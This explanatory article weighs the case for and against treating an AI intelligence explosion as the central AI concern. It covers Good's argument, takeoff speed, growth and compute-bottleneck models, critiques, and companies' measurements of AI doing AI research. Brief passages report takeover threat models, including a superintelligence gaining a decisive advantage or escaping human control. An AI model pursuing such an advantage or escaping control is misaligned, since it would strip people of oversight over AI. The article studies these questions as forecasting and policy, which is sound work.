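# The intelligence explosion as the central concern about AI: the case for and against

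## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it would mean to put it first

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI so fast that years of progress happen in months or less. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, but for most of that time it was speculation about machines nobody knew how to build. It became a practical question in the mid-2020s, when the companies with the most capable AI systems began using those systems to help develop their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to start preparing at the highest level. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. Other researchers expect AI to change society over decades, and would rather focus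 on harms that people can already observe. The two camps disagree about how likely an explosion is, and about whether the mere possibility of one should outrank every other concern about AI.

### Good's argument and its hidden step

The name comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. It might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good published the fuller argument six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It runs like this:

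1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than any that people can design.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, until human intelligence is left far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

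Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition. The argument depends almost entirely on the "and so on" in step 4, and Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this repetition is only implicit in Good's original passage. Even if a machine can design a better one, its successor may not be able to do the same. For the series to run away, each improvement must be no harder for the machine making it than the previous improvement was for its predecessor.

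The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this assumption the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, fifty generations multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. In an example from Chalmers, the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, and intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it began. Good's first three steps are compatible with either outcome, because in both cases every machine designs a better one.

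Chalmers adds that the thesis could also fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems turn out not to be better designers. But the thesis does not have to hold forever. A limited number of steps (Chalmers suggests a hundred) would be enough if they add up to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Good had neither the growth mathematics nor the data needed to tell which series AI research resembles.

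### From Vinge to Bostrom

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took a darker view of the same reasoning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after. He wrote that he would be surprised if this intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good had added the proviso that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge answered that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected greater intelligence to speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale, until existing models of the future became useless. Vinge called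 this the singularity, and the term came into common use.

Chalmers turned the idea into an argument with three premises, which a critic could attack one at a time. The first is that there will be AI at human level. The second is that if there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any human ("AI+"). The third is that if there is AI+, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse ("AI++"). Each premise carries the qualification "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers meant disasters, disinclination or active prevention. He allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step, though he thought "within years" a reasonable guess for the later steps. The argument could therefore succeed even if superintelligence arrived too slowly for anyone today to call it an explosion.

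The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* put speed at the centre. Bostrom asked how long AI would take to go from roughly human level to superintelligence, a question now discussed as takeoff speed, and argued that a system which pulled ahead fast enough could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A "fast" takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, and a "moderate" one months or years. Bostrom thought it highly likely that one or the other would occur. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique of Good, Chalmers and Bostrom, works out what one of Bostrom's models implies: intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9, and approaches infinity at 18. The growth assumption matters even if intelligence never becomes infinite, because nearly all of the change comes in the last part of the curve, when there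 is least time to react.

### Four things that people run together

Discussion of the subject often slides between four ideas, and evidence for one of them can pass for evidence for the next.

AI research automation is the share of AI development work that AI systems do. At Anthropic, for instance, Chan and colleagues report that the proportion of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Most of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected a gradual climb, with AI first speeding up human researchers, then handling parts of a project under human direction, then running whole research cycles. A rise in the share of work automated does not establish whether research is getting faster.

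Recursive self-improvement requires a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones, with people doing less and less of the work. Suppose an AI system finds a faster way to multiply matrices, the basic arithmetic of training AI. The next system then costs less to train, so the same money buys a more capable one, which finds a further saving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the loop can run through many AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres, and need not involve one program rewriting its own code, so long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Ord uses the term broadly, to include loops in which people still do almost all the work and loops whose gains quickly dwindle.

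If the loop is strong enough, it produces an intelligence explosion. In one of Chan and colleagues' projections, the pace of AI progress rises tenfold, so that a year's worth of progress at the present rate takes about five weeks. Definitions differ enough that a careful respondent could expect an explosion under one and not under another. Field and colleagues told their interviewees that past a certain point the process sustains itself without human intervention, whereas Chan and colleagues require only the dramatic acceleration. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a 2023 survey that asked machine learning researchers about technological progress in general becoming more than ten times faster in under five years.

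Finally, superintelligence could arrive slowly. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), counts a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. Recursive improvement is one of four routes the report describes. The others are more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and large collectives of AI systems working together. If AI reached the level of an ordinary person and stayed there while the cost of running it fell fourfold a year, a workload that cost a billion dollars at the start would cost a little under a thousand dollars after ten years. Organisations could then run enormous numbers of copies together and surpass any human institution, even though no AI had ever designed a cleverer one.

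Some people hold such in-between positions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts a debate between two AI safety researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the jump to superintelligence to take between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano accepted that AI that develops AI would lead to runaway growth, but he expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. He forecast that the world economy would double over four years before it ever doubled in one, which would leave a period of unmistakable warning.

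### What "central" can mean

"Central", like "explosion", has several meanings. Someone who calls the intelligence explosion the central concern about AI may mean that it has the largest stakes, that it would cause the other risks, that it is the most urgent problem, that it is the most neglected, or that policy should address it first. Some authors accept certain of these claims and not others.

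Chalmers wrote that a singularity would be among the most important events in the history of the planet, so even a small chance of one justifies thinking about how to influence it. But Chalmers did not see it as urgent, and in 2010 would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the clearest example of the causal sense. Its list of "grand challenges" includes AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, the concentration of power, the treatment of digital minds, the governance of space and the corruption of public knowledge. The explosion is central in this view because it would pack a century of change into a decade, bringing on many problems together. One can accept this without thinking that any single item on the list is the worst thing AI could do. It is also possible to fear superintelligence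 most of all while seeing the explosion as only a contributing factor. Hastings-Woodhouse holds that AI smarter than humans could threaten human survival whether or not it came from rapid self-improvement, and that an explosion would increase the danger.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom identified automating AI research as *one of* the most severe and urgent AI risks. Chan and colleagues call preparation for an explosion *an* urgent priority because progress would move faster than ordinary policymaking once an explosion began, so any safeguards have to exist beforehand. Neither statement puts the explosion first, and a person could endorse both while considering AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, equally urgent.

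Neglect is a further, separate consideration. Hastings-Woodhouse put the share of AI research devoted to safety work of all kinds at 1 to 3 per cent in early 2025. A low share might mean that extra effort would achieve a lot, but people sometimes neglect a problem because they see no way to make progress on it. The share also doesn't measure the size of the problem.

Vinge thought the stakes could hardly be larger and the date was near, but he saw little use in prohibition. He argued that automation's competitive advantage was so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first, though he did think people could influence the starting conditions. Conversely, a legislator who doubts that an explosion will happen can still support Chan and colleagues' first request, that companies report how much of their research is done by AI. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, the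 slower the takeoff a person expects, the more they should work on steering governments and companies, and the less on getting every technical detail right in advance. Someone who expects the most sudden takeoff may therefore have the least use for legislation.

### The priority claim

The strongest position combines several of these senses. It holds that the intelligence explosion should outrank other AI concerns in attention, money or policy. Call this the priority claim. It needs five premises:

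1. AI that improves AI would accelerate progress. The gains from each round would have to outrun the rising difficulty of research, and limits such as scarce computing power, by enough to compress years into months.
2. This could happen soon, early enough for decisions made now to affect how it goes.
3. Speed is what makes the outcome dangerous. The same abilities, arriving over decades, would leave people time to find faults and adapt.
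4. The possible loss outweighs other harms even when discounted for uncertainty.
5. Acting on it now does more good than acting on other harms.

Premise 1 contains Good's hidden assumption. Premise 2 uses the weak word "could" because the claim does not require an explosion to be likely. But the less likely an explosion is, the greater the loss in premise 4 must be to compensate. How to weigh a small chance of losing everything against a certainty of losing something is partly a question about values, so better measurements of AI progress will not settle it.

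A person can reject one of the premises and still be worried. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be just as dangerous if it arrived slowly rejects premise 3, and will want to put the control of superintelligence first, treating an explosion as one way superintelligence could arrive. Someone who accepts premises 1 to 4 but sees nothing useful to do yet rejects premise 5, and may agree that an explosion is the worst thing that could happen but still spend the next dollar on something else.

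The main alternative is the governance view, which holds that AI will transform society over years or decades, and that people should manage its many harms through law, institutions and resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a well-known version, which treats AI as a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues summarise the possibility as AI having profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and at a rate that lets societies adapt without large disruption. People who hold the governance view can still think that AI is important and catastrophe possible, since many smaller harms could gradually weaken a society without a single decisive event. They disagree with putting an intelligence explosion first. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, criticised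 a tendency to dwell on radical long-term outcomes while overlooking "the broad spectrum of opportunities and challenges" that AI presents. Thorstad, who quotes the panel, names bias, opaque systems and distorted labour markets as issues with better evidence. Work on such problems can start from cases that have already occurred, and regulators can check whether a remedy helped and change it if it did not. People who hold this view think such work is also the sounder way to prepare for more powerful AI, because society will have to rely on the courts, regulators and habits of oversight it builds for present harms.

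## Whether AI that improves AI would speed up or slow down

Premise 1 of the priority claim depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI speeds up research, as adding more and better researchers would. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the one before, which slows research down. Economists measure the balance between these effects with a single number, r, the returns to research. Tom Davidson, who works at the research group Forethought, defines r as the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort to date doubles. Software usually counts as twice as good if it gets the same result with half the computing power. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, it makes the software only about 1.4 times as good.

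### The growth condition

Call the quality of the software S and the total research effort to date E, and choose units so that both start at 1. The definition of r then gives S = E^r. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so new effort arrives at a rate proportional to S. The time between doublings follows in three steps:

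1. For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last.
2. Twice as many AI researchers are there to supply it.
3. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

With r at 0.5, for example, each doubling needs four times the effort of the one before. Twice as many researchers do the work, and it takes twice as long. With r at exactly 1 the two effects cancel and doublings come at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth. Above 1 they come faster and faster. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) go like this:

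| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | The tenth doubling | All ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 | 16 days | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 75 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | nearly 5 years | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 512 years | about 1,000 years |

Small differences near 1 matter a great deal. Moving r from 0.8 to 1.2 turns 25 years into about six.

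The starting speed also matters, though discussions of r often leave it out. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The pace would jump before any feedback had time to work. If the first doubling then took one month instead of twelve, ten doublings would take about 25 months even with r at 0.8, compared with ten years at a steady one a year. Premise 1 requires only that years of progress fit into months, so a process that slows down throughout could satisfy it for a while.

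The model also treats AI progress purely as a gain in efficiency, which yields more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

AI systems do not yet do all of AI research, so estimates of r come from the record of human research. If software quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson gather evidence on the pace of software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and use the number of human researchers to approximate effort. They find that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put r above 1. In their model, the first AI systems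 able to automate all of AI development could then produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, without any increase in computing power.

Estimates of the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models put much of the probability above 1, but the ranges include values below 1. Headcount is also a poor measure of research effort, because the computing power available to each researcher grew over the same years. If that extra computing power produced some of the progress, extra researchers alone would have achieved less than the ratio implies. This matters because the model assumes that researchers are added while the supply of chips stays fixed.

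Davidson and Houlden then simulated how large an explosion might be, using inputs that included r, the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software, and the losses from having many researchers work in parallel. They guessed there was about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

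A group of economists produced a newer calibration in September 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the loop into three links and multiply them. The first is r. The second is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates without any growth in chips or staff. (The simple derivation above assumed that the second and third links multiply to exactly 1, because doubling S doubled the number of researchers.)

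To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples, which gives a value of 1. For the third link they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Nobody has a good measurement of the second link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. They find that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent. The index rose by 16 points between two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that using Claude had made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of 9 per cent a point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but seemed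 to be getting stronger. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also doubts that one is imminent.

Choosing a different published estimate for a single input is enough to change this result. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the fastest, from early 2026, is tenfold a year. Using ten instead of three in the same calculation gives an r of about 2.1 and lowers the bar from 15 to about 7 per cent a point, which 9 per cent clears. But there are good reasons not to change that estimate alone. Research effort has probably sped up as well: OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would work out at only about 4 per cent a point, below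 even the lower bar.

### How long one trip round the loop takes

The growth condition assumes that improvement is continuous, with every small gain feeding straight back into research. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it governs how extreme an explosion can become.

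He illustrates this with an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The curve goes to infinity only because the steps shrink towards nothing. Put a floor of one month under them, and no more than twelve fit into any year, each adding a finite amount. Capability could still outrun every exponential, since each step might multiply it by more than the last, but it would be finite on any date one cared to name. The formula economists normally use has no room for this case. It makes the rate of improvement proportional to some power of current capability, so any growth faster than exponential heads for infinity. (Ord uses the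 letter r for that power. It is a different quantity from the r in this section, though the threshold for both is 1.)

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time, the time each round of AI improvement takes. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better ways of training a model take months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fast rounds improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so their gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. He finds it plausible that progress would start at a human pace, accelerate as AI shortens the generation time, continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and eventually level off.

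Eth and Davidson see the months needed for training as one of two main obstacles to an explosion. They argue that better algorithms have made training runs more efficient, so the runs could keep getting shorter. Ord grants that the runs could shorten by a substantial factor but expects them to hit a limit.

None of this helps a sceptic about premise 1, because enormous growth would undermine their position almost as much as infinite growth. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of human-paced progress every year without any further acceleration. His result about measurement matters more. Whether growth runs away depends on the returns over the entire path, and better returns later can make up for a run of poor ones. So without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm an explosion or rule one out. Ord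 would still count a measured return above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. But the estimates lie close to that threshold, where measurements are too noisy to distinguish growth that runs away from growth that fizzles out.

### The compute bottleneck

The other main obstacle that Eth and Davidson consider is the compute bottleneck. AI researchers need chips to run experiments. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but only enough chips to test a few hundred ideas, most of the researchers would have to wait for chips.

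Economists model it with a production function that has two inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard one:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is computing power for research, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight on computing power. The important parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. They are good substitutes if σ is above 1, because clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments, and poor substitutes if it is below 1.

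Take equal weights and σ = 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and the formula simplifies to F = 2KL/(K + L). Hold computing power at 1 and let L grow. Once L is very large, K + L is almost the same as L, the two cancel, and F approaches 2. Unlimited free AI labour would no more than double the research effort. With better substitution the picture is completely different:

| AI labour multiplied by | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2.58 |
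| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
| no limit | 2 | no limit | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu's condition for explosive growth depends on σ. If σ is above 1, it reduces to the condition already derived, r above 1. If σ is exactly 1, AI labour counts only in proportion to its weight, and with equal weights r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed chips requires each advance in algorithms to make further advances so much easier that growth would be explosive even with constant, human-only research. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

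The ceiling may still be high. If σ is 0.8 and the weights are equal, unlimited labour can multiply effort by at most 16. If σ is 0.5 but computing power has a weight of only one tenth, the limit is ten. Either limit would leave room for years of progress in months. Poor substitution therefore rules out runaway growth on a fixed stock of chips, but it rules out premise 1 only if substitution is poor enough.

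Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to prices between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies moved heavily towards the cheaper input, computing power and researchers must be good substitutes. They estimate σ at 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible.

A second version of the estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, which kept growing, rather than computing power as such. It counts how many near-full-size experiments a company could run by dividing its research computing power by the amount used to train its models. These experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. The cost of one experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not replace experiments with staff.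 The estimate of σ becomes −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same 27 data points, one for each company in each year, therefore support both an explosion and a halt. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, but they note that if raw computing power were the correct input, adding model size to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, and it clearly did. The data for the second version are worse, however. The companies don't publish their research computing power, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate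 "could be badly wrong" as a result. Another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, has 90 per cent of research and development computing power going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. The sources may define experiments and training differently, but when estimates for the same year differ this much, it is hard to be confident that the ratio stayed constant for a decade.

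Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck objection by arguing that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments. This works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, but not if they have to test ideas near the size of the latest model. Whitfill and Wu note that a better algorithm makes the compute for training and the compute for research go further by the same proportion, so the number of full-size experiments stays the same. AI systems doing the research could get around this if they became better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

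Evidence about past algorithms suggests that their benefits depend on the scale of training. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the main stage of training became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scales but only 1.5 times at small ones. If better algorithms help mainly when models grow, a brilliant AI researcher with a fixed supply of chips would produce ideas that nobody could yet use. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less discouraging explanation, which is that researchers may have found large-scale improvements because they were building ever larger models, and might have found others if chips had been scarce.

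The supply of chips can also grow, because more capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the one in which AI improves algorithms and could sustain acceleration by itself, although they expect it to be slower. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who leads research at Anthropic, takes seriously the possibility that both loops will operate together. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports his warning that full automation of AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

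### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with people who predict explosive growth, and that they have not met it. He considers accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth is common, but it tends to stop. A well-known 1960 model fitted the history of world population well but projected an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations instead projects that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

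Thorstad's central argument is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Computer chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

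This is a sound reason to expect diminishing returns, but r already includes them, and the chip example shows that returns can diminish while r stays well above 1. Over those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times. Research productivity fell eighteenfold while the pace of improvement held steady, so research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That makes r for chips roughly 5. Even though ideas became much harder to find, progress would have accelerated sharply if each doubling of chip capacity had doubled research effort. It did not, because chip research also needed people, factories and capital. The obstacle was therefore that better chips did too little to increase research effort, and the compute bottleneck would be the same kind of obstacle.

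Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks limit improvement. If nine tenths of an algorithm's work can become arbitrarily fast but the rest cannot speed up, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect something like this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model training that suit it and then stalls on the rest. Some improvements also have low ceilings, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

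He then questions whether faster computers are much more intelligent. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance. Ord's paper contains a reply to this, at least for games. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so a steady climb in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether progress looks linear therefore depends as much on the scale as on the progress itself. This doesn't prove Good or Chalmers right, because there is no agreed scale for intelligence, and on some scales the explosion they describe would be barely visible. The loop depends on how much better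 each system is at AI research, which can't be judged from a chess rating.

Thorstad is most persuasive when he examines the arguments for an explosion. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, suggesting that a small difference in ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. The comparison also equates general intelligence with skill at designing machines, though plenty of Turing's contemporaries were presumably as intelligent and designed no computers. Thorstad accepts that Bostrom's suggestions, such as training AI on far more text or running it on better hardware, are plausible ways for AI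 to improve, but says they give no reason to expect improvement as large and prolonged as an explosion needs.

Eth and Davidson's estimates are a better kind of evidence than the Turing example, since they draw on years of data from several fields. They still cover only the progress that human researchers have already made, so Ord's point about local measurement applies to them, as it does to Thorstad's examples. Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than premise 1, that growth will continue until machines exceed people by several orders of magnitude. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect a few years of progress to happen in a few months.

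### Whether AI research has checkable answers

Past returns would be a poor guide if AI turned out to be unusually good at AI research. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that it will be, which is why he now expects superintelligence by 2030. His evidence is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 AI could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in the autumn of 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field, in 88 hours. A proof is either right or wrong, so an AI system can make an enormous number of attempts and learn from the result of each.

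Patel accepts that AI has so far shown little ability to ask deep questions or open up new areas of mathematics. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model more capable. Persistent trial and error and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields would therefore achieve more there than in mathematics, where the aim is human understanding. One of his examples is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A researcher at an AI company argued to him that people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

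Cindy Wu raised the most relevant objection on the social network X. She argued that much of the work in AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game, and that Patel had assumed this hard part was already done. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered that good measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which is the basis of the main stage of training. Others would be how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He added that advances found using one narrow measure have often worked more broadly. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, for example, and it also proved good at generating images.

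Wu's objection was also about data. Patel concedes much of this point, since a study he helped pay for found that better data explained more of the progress in that main stage between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. But public data sets improved mostly because researchers filtered text more cleverly and generated artificial text. Patel thinks AI could do this work, as it is machine learning research. Cunningham and colleagues are less sure that data can keep improving this way. They think filtering is probably a one-time boost, although AI may be able to help produce the data used in later stages of training.

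Patel's comparison has its own weakness, because checking whether a new training method works can take far more computing than verifying a proof. It requires training a model, perhaps a large one, which can cost millions of dollars in computing time. Compute therefore remains a bottleneck even when the results are easy to judge. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing takes little compute, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new model designs.

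They also separate the narrow capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could keep getting better at optimising code and solving mathematical problems while progress elsewhere stayed slow, and they think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one. Patel agrees that today's systems are narrow, noting that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. But he expects the narrow skill of AI research to produce generally capable systems anyway, by making as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. AI's success in mathematics doesn't settle this disagreement, because mathematics is one of the narrow domains.

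### What would decide the matter

AI companies could now measure several of the quantities that determine whether progress would accelerate or fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the computing power used to train recent models, which would improve the estimates of r, and their research spending on staff, experiments and AI labour. When Cunningham and colleagues wrote, they had no data on spending on AI labour. Ord wants companies to report their generation times, because a shortening loop is a sign of acceleration that a capability score could miss. It is harder to find out how much better algorithms can get on existing chips, and nobody knows the limit. Even with an r of 2, acceleration would soon end if only three doublings were left.

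The largest uncertainty is how well researchers can substitute for computing power, since the two published estimates from the same data lie on opposite sides of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The survey would probably not be enough. In the production function with equal weights, doubling the researchers raises effort by about 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by about 47 per cent if it is 2.58, and a manager's guess is unlikely to distinguish the two. With a hundred times the researchers, effort doubles in the first case and rises thirty-fivefold in the second. No company could hire that many researchers, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents on one project,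 keep the computing power for experiments fixed, and measure how much faster the project went.

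## What measurements inside AI companies show

Premise 2 of the priority claim is that an intelligence explosion could begin soon enough for today's decisions to affect it. The companies that build the leading models hold most of the relevant evidence. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on their own use of AI in research, and that autumn Anthropic let an outside group examine its internal data.

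### What a share of the work measures

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, described Anthropic's figures as showing that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, up from 1 per cent in March. This is one of three kinds of measurement in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two cover how well people oversee AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and how the company divides its computing power.

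The share of the work that Claude does doesn't convert directly into a speed-up. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people took as long as before on the other 74 per cent, the whole would take 74 per cent of the time, or be about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because people also use Claude for work they lead themselves. It could be smaller if Claude's share includes tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, or if people spend much of the saved time checking results. The share's rapid rise is more striking than its level, but extending the trend to 100 per cent assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the early ones.

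OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute going to coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. This measures how much compute the company puts into AI labour. The rise could mean that agents became far more useful, or that OpenAI gave them more work at falling returns.

Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its software, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged about eight times as much code as in the early 2020s. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Tom's Hardware reported two results that better show what Claude can do. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic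 also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks like this one, where results are easy to test.

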